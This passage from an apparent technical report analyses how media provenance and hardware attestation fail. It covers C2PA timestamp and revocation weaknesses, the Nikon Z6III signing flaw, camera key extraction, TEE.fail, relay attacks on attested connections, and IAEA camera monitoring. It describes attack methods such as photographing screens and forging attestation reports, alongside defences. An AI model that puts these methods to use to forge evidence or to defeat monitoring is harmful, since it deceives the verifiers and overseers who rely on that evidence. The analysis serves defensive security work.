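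Even with this design, the insurer would depend on the device's protected software to report accurately on the sensor's authentication, so Jang seems to go too far in arguing that the verifier would have no need to trust the device's software. The design is also described in a white paper informed by prototyping and is not a product on sale.

| How the device signs | Protection for the key | Where false pixels could still enter |
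|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program on a PC | Often hard to copy, but other programs may be able to use it | Almost anywhere before signing |
| Pixel 10 | Security chip, with attestation before certification | Scene, sensor link or compromised operating system |
| Authenticated sensor and TEE, as Jang proposes | TEE | Scene, or a fault in the sensor or protected software |

Apple's sensor signs with its own key, so a checking service can test the sensor's signature directly. AInauten's *Apple's new iPhone camera mode promises to prove your photo isn't AI* reports that this signing works only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only when the user selects Reference mode. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27* concluded in August 2026, from a test version of the software, that Apple's system doesn't use C2PA. If that is still true, a picture desk needs separate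 procedures for iPhone and C2PA photographs.

An adversary can still manipulate the scene in all these designs. Sony tries to address part of this problem with a depth check that can distinguish a solid subject from a flat screen, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers photos but not video.

### The formal analysis of C2PA

In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of checking programs, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. Their policy summary extends the criticism to versions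 2.3 and 2.4.

Researchers built a formal model of the protocol to work out what each party can safely conclude when an adversary interferes with the messages. They found that the signing device and the checking program agree on the assertions but not on the timestamp. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an adversary can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature.

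An honest authority's timestamp can't be earlier than the time of signing. This also holds for a replacement timestamp, so replacing the original can't make the signature look older than it is. It can make the signature look newer, which would help a tenant present a photograph of last year's leak as recent. A later timestamp can also discredit a genuine photograph by making it appear that the device signed it after its certificate was revoked.

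Golaszewski and colleagues suggest including timestamped evidence in the signed assertions. If the device obtained a timestamp T₀ just before signing and included it in the signed data, the verifier would know that the signing time s fell between T₀ and the outer timestamp T (T₀ ≤ s ≤ T). Replacing the outer timestamp could then do much less harm.

Revocation is another weak point because C2PA's specification doesn't require checking programs to look for it. The specification recommends that the signing program fetch the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, but a status report from the day of signing can't reveal a theft discovered a month later. More than six months after Nikon revoked a camera's certificate, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one certified checking program labeled a forged picture valid and another labeled it invalid. Neither program reported the revocation.

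They blame such disagreements on missing information, such as version numbers, and on rules that leave too much freedom to the programs that check files. They also say that certification relies largely on what manufacturers report about their own products, without examining how the products work.

The researchers also changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, which was in the exclusion range, and a certified checking program displayed the false location without a warning. They also describe a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months. An insurer should save the full result of its check with the file and make sure the file has a timestamp before the certificate expires.

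Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of its security goals and isn't ready for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. According to UMBC's *Talk* (2026), which announced a lecture by two of them two months earlier, C2PA did achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. The difference seems to come mainly from revocation. A forger with a compromised key can defeat every guarantee if nobody checks whether the certificate has been revoked. The summary doesn't show that a forger without a key can change the protected pixels of a signed photograph undetected. A newspaper that checks revocation itself and ignores unprotected data is therefore better placed than a reader who relies on an icon.

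C2PA had answered earlier critics in September 2025 by arguing that its certificate format has worked in other fields for more than 30 years, that users can add timestamps and certificate status after signing, and that the conformance programme provides assurance about products. The first argument doesn't address the new criticism, since Golaszewski and colleagues accept the underlying cryptography and object to how C2PA combines it. The two sides flatly disagree about certification, because C2PA says its programme allows third-party testing.

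Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. One concerned the first Pixel 10 software, which had left important photo metadata out of the signed claim. But they say that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Attacks that make real media look fake

An accurate record can still mislead people. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. In one example, someone uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph. The tool correctly records that it used AI on part of the picture. If a website reduces this record to the label "AI-generated", people may dismiss the whole photograph.

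Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show where the edit took place and, when possible, a small copy of the original. A reader could then see that the AI had altered a patch of sky and not the people in the street. This would work only if social media sites preserved these details.

In the opposite attack, a forger signs an AI picture with a stolen certificate and labels it as a camera capture. Stopping this depends on someone reporting the theft and the checking site updating its list of trusted signers.

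Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of evidence from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints to decide which results are safe to show the public. A watermark is a hidden signal in the picture, and a fingerprint is a code that stays similar when the picture changes slightly. Only 20 combinations justified high confidence. In those, either the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Young and colleagues would generally keep weaker matches for forensic investigators.

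### Files without credentials

C2PA doesn't prevent anyone from removing a manifest. Soon after the Pixel 10 launched, Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) reported that the phone's credentials could be removed. Platforms also remove manifests, without intending to deceive, when they resize or recompress uploads with software that doesn't support C2PA.

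A watermark or fingerprint can help a verifier find a stored copy of the lost manifest. But if the platform has recompressed the picture, its hash won't match the one in the manifest, so the recovered manifest can't prove that nobody made other changes. Fingerprints can also match similar pictures, and C2PA recommends that a person review such matches.

Most files never had a manifest, and a phone that signs may not sign everything. Google's 2025 launch description of the Pixel Camera covers only JPEG photos. Google Messages began showing credentials in 2026, but Sood (2026) notes in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the app offers no such information for media without them and doesn't judge whether anything is real.

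A missing credential is weak evidence of fakery today because few genuine photographs carry one. Suppose 1% of genuine photographs reach an insurer with a valid credential and no fakes do. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If 90% of genuine photographs arrived with credentials, it would multiply the odds by 10. A newspaper whose staff all use signing cameras could therefore reasonably question an unsigned staff photograph, but would not have the same reason to question an unsigned picture from a passer-by.

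Young and colleagues expect the public to become more suspicious of unsigned media as credentials spread. This could hurt people who film human rights abuses with whatever device they have. Labelling only AI content causes the reverse problem. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people wrongly assume that anything without a label is not AI.

### Privacy

Provenance data that helps an insurer can also identify and endanger a source. World Privacy Forum, which examines these risks in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, notes that the metadata can include a precise location and details about the creator. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software that supports C2PA. She later wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing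 to reporters anonymously, but the provenance data could reveal who she is.

C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* acknowledges that someone could misuse stores of manifests to track content and restrict free expression. It also mentions laws that make journalists register their identity. Viewers face a risk too, because a manifest can link to data on a remote server, and the server's operator might then see the network address of everyone who checks the file.

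Google's Pixel 10 uses a new key and certificate for every photograph, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys. Google's certificate authority doesn't require a user account or log network addresses. The same protection stops the insurer from using the certificates to confirm that two photographs came from the tenant's phone.

Two of the weaknesses identified in the formal analysis also stem from efforts to protect privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional because asking an authority about one certificate can reveal which file someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues propose letting checking programs download a list of all revoked certificates, which C2PA currently forbids. Excluding the location from the hash lets a photographer delete it, but also lets anyone else replace it. The researchers suggest additional signatures that would permit deletion without permitting undetected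 changes. C2PA already has a safer method for removing assertions, which requires the claim to declare any removal.

### Legal duties on makers of cameras and phones

California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, requires manufacturers of capture devices to offer users the option of embedding hidden provenance data in what they record, and to switch it on by default. The data must identify the manufacturer, the device, and the time and date. The requirement covers devices first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028, and applies only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. The law doesn't set a minimum assurance level, so a device could comply and still provide weaker evidence than a Pixel 10.

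Starting on 1 January 2027, the same law prohibits large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from uploads, where technically feasible. The European Union's AI Act also has provenance rules, but they cover AI systems that generate or manipulate content, not ordinary cameras.

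## Where attestation chains break

An insurer that accepts a signed photograph of a leaking ceiling assumes that the camera pointed at a real ceiling and signed only what its sensor recorded, that nobody else holds the camera's key, and that the camera's maker certified that key honestly. If a remote server processed the picture, the insurer also assumes that the server's protected hardware did not leak its secrets and that the attestation report came from the machine that processed it. Each assumption is a link in the attestation chain, and every kind of link has publicly failed at least once.

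The damage from an extracted key depends largely on how many devices are affected. If every camera of a model holds the same secret key, someone who extracts it from one camera can forge photographs that appear to come from any of them. If each camera has its own key, the thief can impersonate only that camera, and the manufacturer can revoke its certificate without harming other owners. But the same extraction method may work on other cameras. A verifier therefore needs to know how many devices share the stolen key and how many have the weakness that exposed it.

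### A sound camera pointed at a screen

A chain can break at the scene, where the verifier assumes that the light entering the lens came from the objects in the picture. A forger can make that assumption false by photographing a screen or a print, without access to the camera's internals. Most of the passive liveness systems the US government tested failed to catch enough attacks of this kind.

Depth data can help. A phone with two lenses sees each object from two slightly different positions, so a nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one does. If the lenses are a distance B apart and the focal length is f, measured in pixels, an object at distance Z shifts by

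d = fB / Z.

heise online's *Photo news* notes that cameras with C2PA signing often store autofocus data about the depth of objects in the picture. The distances vary widely in a street scene, but on a screen they all lie on one flat surface.

The measurement gets worse quickly as distance grows. Rearranging the formula gives Z = fB/d, so a small error Δd in the shift causes an error in distance of about

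ΔZ ≈ Z² Δd / (fB).

Suppose the lenses are 1 cm apart, the focal length f is 3,000 pixels and the phone measures the shift between the two images to within half a pixel. At half a metre the distance is accurate to about 4 mm, but at 10 metres the error is about 1.7 metres. The check can therefore expose a flat screen close to the phone, but it is little use for verifying a crowd on the far side of a square.

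Another reason depth data works poorly for the tenant's ceiling is that a real ceiling is also flat. The claims handler could still check whether the measured distance is plausible for a ceiling. Depth data doesn't help if the tenant throws real water at the ceiling.

Recapture detection checks a picture for signs that it is a photograph of another image. The best-known sign is moiré, the wavy stripes that appear when two slightly mismatched fine grids overlap. If a screen's pixels appear on the camera sensor 1.05 sensor pixels apart, the two grids realign every 21 sensor pixels, producing faint stripes at that spacing. Other signs include reflections on the glass, bands from the screen's refresh cycle and a narrower range of colours than the original scene had.

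The traces that a screen leaves in a recaptured photo fade when the lens blurs the screen's grid or a website shrinks the picture. A recapture detector is a type of artifact detector, so it has the same trouble with false alarms and with adversaries who can try repeatedly. Some genuine evidence also shows a screen, such as a tenant's photo of a water meter's display, and correctly detecting that screen would not be evidence of fraud.

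heise online argues that a photographed monitor isn't enough to undermine signed photographs, because the signed record also covers who took the picture, where and when. A picture of the US president has little credibility if an unknown person took it in a remote village. That is a good reply for a newspaper that knows its photographers. It is less useful to the insurer, because a tenant who photographs a screen at home will have the right name, place and date.

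Photographing a screen exposes no key, so there is none to revoke, and no software update would fix every camera. Each forgery affects one picture, but the method works with any brand of camera. The insurer's best response is to get more evidence from the scene, such as a visit or a short continuous video that starts at the front door.

### The signing function: the Nikon Z6III

A signing camera should sign only the pixels its own sensor recorded. In 2025, Nikon's Z6III signed pixels that its sensor had not recorded, although nobody had stolen its key or broken its cryptography.

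Nikon's firmware 2.00 for the Z6 III, released on 27 August 2025, introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service, which adds C2PA records to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that one of the camera's ordinary functions could import image data from elsewhere, and that the camera would sign the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that a picture made this way passed the online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that Adobe co-founded. Horshack needed a camera with signing enabled, but he didn't have to open it or alter its software.

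Over the following weeks Horshack went further and got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* notes that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one, not a photograph of a screen. Depth data and recapture detection are meant to catch photographs of screens, so they would not have addressed this attack.

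Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced the notice, in which Nikon promised an update once it had corrected the problem. Nikon later stopped issuing certificates and revoked all those it had issued since the launch. Honest customers lost their evidence too, because Nikon told them that their credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". All the cameras shared the faulty firmware, so a valid signature from any of them no longer showed whether a picture was a real capture or an import.

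A weakness in C2PA's checking rules, which Golaszewski and colleagues later analysed, then undermined revocation. PetaPixel reported that the available checking tools could look up revoked certificates but didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned the lookup on, his forgeries failed the check. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to run the lookup by default.

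The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures until it next connected to Nikon's service. Those pictures would pass verification unless the checker looked up revocations. According to heise online, Nikon also switched off its online verification for all its cameras, so owners of other models lost the service because of a fault in one.

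PetaPixel and Horshack suggested that the camera either refuse to combine unsigned image data with a new photograph or leave any combined picture unsigned. heise online proposed that manufacturers check each other's firmware for such faults before release, even if this delays new products. It judged that the actual harm was probably small, because few people relied on the credentials yet.

Nikon withdrew trust quickly, but a year or more later the service apparently still hasn't resumed. It remained disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon updated the Z6III's firmware again in October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) cover lenses, menus and exposure faults, with no mention of a repair to signing or a restart of the service.

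Protected software on servers can have the same type of fault. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) considers a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that works correctly but takes its instructions from an ordinary program outside. If an attacker replaces the outside program, the attacker chooses the inputs to the inside program, yet the report on the inside program can remain valid. The paper proposes also measuring the outside program when it calls the inside one.

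### Extracted and leaked keys

A signature identifies a camera only if nobody else can use the camera's key. Canon and Nikon sold cameras with image authentication long before C2PA existed, and the Russian software company ElcomSoft extracted keys from both makers' cameras.

ElcomSoft announced the Canon result in November 2010 and published absurd pictures that passed Canon's own authenticity check, including one of an astronaut with a Soviet flag on the Moon. In April 2011 it announced that it had also extracted a signing key from a Nikon camera, through a flaw that it said affected every Nikon model with image authentication. Both attacks required physical access to a camera and the skill to read data from its memory. The public learned of the weaknesses because ElcomSoft announced them. A forger with the same key could have kept it secret, and nobody could have identified the fakes by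 checking their signatures.

Canon's system used message authentication codes (MACs), and in one version all cameras of a model shared the same secret key. Anyone who extracted the key from one camera could forge pictures from any other camera of that model. ElcomSoft's researcher, Dmitry Sklyarov, concluded that Canon could do nothing for cameras already on sale. For later models, he recommended keeping the key inside a chip that computes the MAC and never releases the key. The security chip in Google's Pixel 10 follows the same principle.

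For years, manufacturers installed attestation keys in Android phones at the factory, and Google's compatibility rules required large groups of phones, usually at least 100,000, to share a key. This was for privacy, because a key unique to one phone would let apps and websites track its owner. But when a shared key leaks, anyone with a copy can make a modified phone look like an intact one from that group. People who modify their phones have circulated leaked keys online and used them to pass integrity checks of the kind banks rely on.

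Google publishes a list of revoked attestation certificates, which a verifier should check every time. But if 20 fraudsters are using a key shared by 100,000 phones, revoking it stops them and also makes attestation fail on every honest phone that uses it. A bank would then need another way to verify those customers.

In 2022 Google described a replacement, remote key provisioning, which it made optional in Android 12 and compulsory for phones launching with Android 13. The factory records only the public half of a key pair unique to each phone. The phone later proves its identity to Google's servers and receives temporary certificates for fresh attestation keys. If a thief extracts one of these keys, its certificate soon expires, and Google can refuse to issue more to that phone without affecting others. Apps see only the temporary keys, so the design still protects privacy. Older phones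 keep their factory keys, so a bank that accepts those phones still depends on the revocation list.

### TEE.fail and the protected processor

Keeping a key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) helps only if the TEE keeps it secret. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from it. The researchers tested recent Intel and AMD server processors, whose TEEs can protect an entire virtual machine (an operating system and its programs running as if on their own computer).

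The researchers observed the traffic between the processor and its memory with a device they built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, as CyberInsider notes. Installing the device and controlling the operating system are easy for the server's owner but hard for someone attacking over the internet.

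The memory traffic is encrypted, but the encryption has a weakness. Write the encrypted form of data m at memory address a as

c = E_K(a, m),

where K is the processor's secret memory key. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same c. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise repetition, and Chuang and colleagues found enough of it to recover a signing key. Intel's earlier TEE for consumer processors added a value v that changed with every write, giving c = E_K(a, v, m), which hides repeats. Chuang and colleagues explain that the change for servers allowed Intel to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

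The keys came from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", which indicates to a verifier that a machine has all its security updates. Rejecting outdated machines, normally sound practice, would therefore not have helped. With such a key, the researchers could sign reports for software that ran with no protection, and the reports would pass a verifier's checks.

Nvidia's confidential computing was affected too, although the researchers didn't extract a key from an Nvidia chip. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that Nvidia's trust anchor is a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI workloads without any TEE protection and still passed attestation. A customer who relies on such a report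 could be sending confidential questions to an AI service whose operator can read them.

A stolen key belongs to one processor, but in some systems built on TEEs, breaking into one TEE compromises the whole system. Chuang and colleagues examined Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside their TEEs. They broke into one machine's TEE, obtained the master key, and could then read the whole network's confidential data. They didn't need the machine's attestation key, so revoking it would not have repaired the damage.

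Neither Intel nor AMD treated the finding as a fault in its products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Schneier (2025) replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

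The vendors had stated the exclusion before the attack. Months earlier, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had warned that because of it, users must trust the place where a protected machine stands. But Schneier has a point about how people use the technology. Chuang and colleagues found services that chose TEEs so that their users wouldn't have to trust the operator, and some let anyone join with a machine at home. A TEE can keep out a cloud company's dishonest system administrator who works remotely, but the manufacturer never promised protection against an operator who can open the case.

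Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with a software update, so a full repair requires new hardware. Software can add randomness to sensitive data before storing it, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that such measures are likely to be expensive. It also reports that no use of the attack outside the laboratory was known at the time of disclosure. The weakness affects product lines from two companies, but an attacker has to reach each machine separately. The result concerns servers and doesn't show that anyone can extract the tenant's key from a phone in the same way.

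### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a cloud service after checking an attestation report. The hospital assumes the machine described in the report will receive the records. In a relay attack, an attacker answers the hospital's challenge with a genuine report from a different machine. The nonce in the challenge doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other machine, which will sign a fresh report.

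A weak report has the form

Sign_AK(M ∥ n),

where AK is the attestation key, M the software measurement and n the nonce. Nothing here refers to the connection over which the hospital will send its data. A stronger report also covers the public key pk of the server at the other end of the encrypted connection:

Sign_AK(M ∥ H(n ∥ pk)).

The hospital can then check that its own connection uses pk. A relayed report contains a different key and fails this check, unless the attacker has obtained the private key that matches pk.

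Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in protected virtual machines, depended on that condition. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) explains that the system tied each report to a temporary key but not to the connection itself. An attacker who extracted the key could redirect the session to another machine, and the customer would accept it. The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD processors.

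Researchers found the flaw by analysing how such protocols attach a report to a connection. They argue in a draft hosted by the IETF (2026) that attestation during the opening handshake may never be enough alone to tie a report to the data that follows. They told the developers on 7 October 2025 and received an acknowledgement in December. The developers announced the flaw publicly on 27 February 2026 and a security advisory followed on 23 March, according to the timeline in a version of the draft. Customers therefore had no public notice for more than four months that the reports might come from the wrong machine.

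Some defences bind the report more tightly to the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes the goal as ensuring that the environment the client approves is also the one that receives the client's unencrypted data. Other designs perform attestation after the handshake, when both ends can derive a value unique to the finished connection. If the report covers that value, an attacker who sits between two connections can't make the report match both, because each connection has a different value.

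Sasaki and colleagues deal with relays between programs on the same server. In their design, two protected programs each derive a secret key from the hardware, and the keys match only if both programs run on the same machine and have the same signer. One program uses its key to check evidence from the other, so evidence from another machine fails the check. They tested the design with Tamarin, a tool that searches a protocol for attacks, but they assume that nobody alters the core of the operating system after startup.

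Another family of defences asks who owns the machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation such as a bank or cloud company sign a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor it keeps in a guarded building. The verifier first checks the ordinary attestation report and then accepts the machine only if

chip ID in the report = chip ID in the owner's certificate,

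and the owner hasn't revoked the certificate. An attacker with a stolen attestation key from a home server still fails, because Intel's or AMD's certificate ties that key to the home server's chip. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the additional check took about five milliseconds.

Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's design also covers AMD and Arm processors, though no production Arm hardware was available for the test.

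An older proposal, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), adds evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the verifier compares its software measurements with those in the processor's report. Sakurai objects that a TPM adds its own weaknesses and is slow, taking about 550 milliseconds to produce its report in that design. A third approach keeps a shared public registry of machines and their locations. It can serve groups that don't trust each other, but adding a machine requires a majority vote and may require members to inspect it in person.

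Knowing the owner doesn't fully replace binding the connection. Sakurai argues that a certificate of ownership also mitigates Cocos-type relays, but assumes that only a physical attack could leak the necessary key and explicitly excludes leaks caused by software bugs. If a bug leaked the key from a well-guarded data centre, an attacker could relay a report from there and the chip ID would match. A careful customer would therefore want both checks.

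Chip IDs are suitable for company servers but not for personal phones, because anyone who saw a phone's permanent ID could use it to link the owner's photographs to each other. In a bank's live check, the attested app can sign the video, so an attestation report relayed from another phone is useless unless that phone also recorded and signed the video.

### Trusting the manufacturer

Every chain ends with a manufacturer's root key, which the verifier accepts without further proof. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (Diikun, 2026) describes a way for two phones to sign a document without a certificate authority. The method still relies on the phone makers' root keys being authentic, so it moves trust from the certificate authority to the phone makers.

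The verifier must trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine devices, protect its root key, write correct security code and resist pressure to sign something false. Sakurai notes that a TEE's manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The manufacturer could therefore produce a validly signed report for a machine that doesn't exist, and checking the signature would not expose the fake.

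A chipmaker's errors are easier to document than its dishonesty. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, this let an attacker load malicious microcode on machines that used AMD's TEE. The attacker needed administrator rights on the machine but not physical access. AMD released updates, and verifiers can require a report to show the corrected version. The faulty check was part of the processor design, so the weakness affected several generations of chips, whereas a key stolen through TEE.fail identifies a single processor.

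Some defenders want a second root of trust so that less depends on the chip maker. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes combining the chip maker's root with one from the data centre operator. How much independence this adds depends on the design. In TEE Anchor, the owner's certificate is public and contains a fixed chip ID, so a dishonest chip maker could copy the ID into a forged report. The TPM design makes that harder, because the forger would also need valid evidence from a second chip that the cloud provider has certified. Neither design helps if the holders of the two roots collude.

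A verifier can further reduce its dependence on any one maker by using devices from unrelated makers. A newspaper that has images of the same event from an iPhone and a Sony camera, taken by two photographers who don't know each other, would be fooled only if both chains failed in a consistent way. An insurer with only one tenant's phone can't do this, so it has to decide whether the claim justifies more suspicion of Apple or Google than usual.

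### A checklist for the chain

A verifier can go through these questions before relying on a signed recording or report. The questions should also cover the sensor link, which often carries unauthenticated pixels.

| Link | What to ask | How far a break spreads | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Could the camera have filmed a screen, a print or a staged event? | One recording, but possible with any camera | Depth data, recapture detection, independent evidence |
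| Sensor link | Does the processor authenticate the sensor's pixels? | One opened device, or every device with the same unprotected design | Authenticated link or signing sensor |
| Signing function | Can any feature bring outside data into a signed file? | Every device with the faulty firmware | Update, then new certificates |
| Key | Is the key unique to the device, and did the checker look up revocations today? | One device if unique; a batch or model if shared | Revocation, protected hardware, short-lived keys |
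| TEE | Who can physically reach the machine, and do other machines share its secrets? | One machine at a time, unless it holds a shared secret | Guarded location now, new memory encryption later |
| Binding | Does the report cover the connection or recording that it supports? | One session at a time, across every installation of a weak protocol | Stronger binding, plus proof of ownership for servers |
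| Root | Who could make the manufacturer sign something false, and would anyone notice? | All devices under that root | Replacing the root; independent evidence |

The answer is often "don't know", especially for the signing function, because manufacturers rarely publish the code. The verifier can still use the evidence but should say in the report which links it accepted without verification.

### The defenders' reply

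Defenders of attestation argue that it makes forgery harder, and that when it fails, it leaves a trail and a way to withdraw trust. They don't claim that the chain is unbreakable. heise online, while criticising Nikon, says that absolute protection against forgery can't exist.

If breaking a link costs C and each successful forgery earns v, the forger breaks even after C/v successful forgeries. At $200 per forgery, $170,000 of equipment pays for itself after 850 forgeries, and $1,000 of equipment after five. TEE.fail considerably weakened the cost argument for servers in an attacker's possession, even allowing for the price of the server and the skill involved. It did not change the cost for attackers without physical access.

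Attestation makes forgeries easier to trace than artifact detection does. A fake that a detector misses usually gives no clue about who made it or how many similar fakes got through. A report forged with a stolen Intel key can still be traced to one processor's certificate, so a verifier who sees the same processor in forty places at once has grounds to reject all forty reports. Designs that protect privacy give up some of this traceability. A Pixel, for example, signs every photograph with a new key.

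Revocation worked in the Nikon case for anyone who checked. Horshack, who had found the flaw, told PetaPixel that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could" to address it quickly. Sakurai argues that owners should be able to revoke their machines themselves, because waiting for a chip manufacturer to process a report takes longer. An insurer that checks revocations can also search old claims and find every photograph that relied on a withdrawn certificate, which it couldn't do with unsigned files.

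These steps start only when somebody notices the break. ElcomSoft, Horshack and Chuang's team published what they found, but a thief has good reason to keep a break secret. A forger who needs to succeed only once may have the money before anyone revokes the certificate. The insurer can limit that loss by settling small claims on a signed photograph alone and sending a plumber to inspect large ones.

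## Sensors that report on an AI system or its hardware

A regulator or a safety team may have to monitor the same party for years, using instruments on that party's premises, whereas an insurer only has to judge a tenant for the length of one claim. An AI company hosts the cameras, meters and records that would show what its models are doing, and a data centre's operator owns the chips that a government might want to monitor. Both have time, physical access and good engineers. Nuclear inspectors and control engineers have worked on similar problems for decades.

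### Nuclear safeguards cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its cameras run around the clock in plants that belong to the inspected country. According to an undated IAEA description, the agency has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide. Its newer cameras keep the image sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys together in a core that detects tampering.

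*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 paper by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, explains how the protection works. The camera signs each image close to the sensor, inside a sealed housing, before sending the data to the inspectors. An inspector later checks the signature and visits the plant to check the housing for marks of tampering. This protects the link between sensor and processor, which is unprotected in most phones.

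But the signature can't show whether somebody has placed a photograph in front of the lens. Baldwin and colleagues suggest positioning cameras so that each one appears in another's view. They also propose lighting the scene with an unpredictable pattern of colours, positions and timings, then checking that the pattern appears in the pictures. The pattern works like a nonce that passes through the scene. A clock on the wall would be a poor substitute, because its owner can set it to any time.

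In a trial version, mirrors carried the picture about two metres to a safeguards camera. A blue spot from a small lamp was visible on a toolbox even in a brightly lit room. The software to find such spots automatically had not yet been written, so the trial demonstrated the optics but didn't measure how often the method would catch a fake.

Even authentic pictures give an inspector only partial evidence. Richter (2008) writes in *Containment and Surveillance* that cameras and seals can only indicate possible diversion, and that they are meant to complement nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors compare a plant's records with measured quantities of material.

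Cryptography also can't make a country keep the cameras. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the voluntary measures in its 2015 nuclear deal, but agreed to let the agency's extra monitoring equipment keep recording, with the data under seal in Iran. That June, an incident damaged the equipment at a centrifuge parts workshop in Karaj. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that inspectors later found one camera destroyed, one badly damaged and two apparently intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

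A year later Iran announced that 27 cameras would be removed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that after a gap of more than three or four weeks, the agency would need much stricter measures to check Iran's declarations. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has since told its board that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's programme for over a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reported that the agency asked the United Nations in September 2026 to hold Iran accountable.

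The agency at least knew that it had lost its view, because it expected data from each camera. An insurer, by contrast, learns almost nothing when a photograph has no credential. A successful forgery would have given the agency no warning. Secure cameras therefore make a host who wants to hide something more likely to do so openly, and what happens next depends on politics.

### False readings that fit the model

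A power grid or chemical plant has many sensors whose readings depend on one another. Software can exploit this to catch a faulty one. It finds the state of the plant, *x*, that best explains all the readings, *z*, and then calculates what is left over:

r = z − h(x),

where h(x) is the set of readings that the plant model predicts for that state. A large r suggests that at least one reading is wrong.

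This check is known to fail when an adversary controls enough sensors to report a set of readings that matches another possible state of the plant. r is then as small as it would be for genuine readings, so the software reports that the plant is healthy but gets its state wrong. Better sensors don't help, because the check tests only whether the readings agree with each other.

One published remedy is to protect selected sensors, for example by signing their readings inside the instrument. If the protected readings are enough on their own to determine the plant's state, any false state must contradict at least one of them, so the operator doesn't have to protect every sensor. The choice of sensors matters more than their number, since five protected gauges on one tank provide little information about the next tank.

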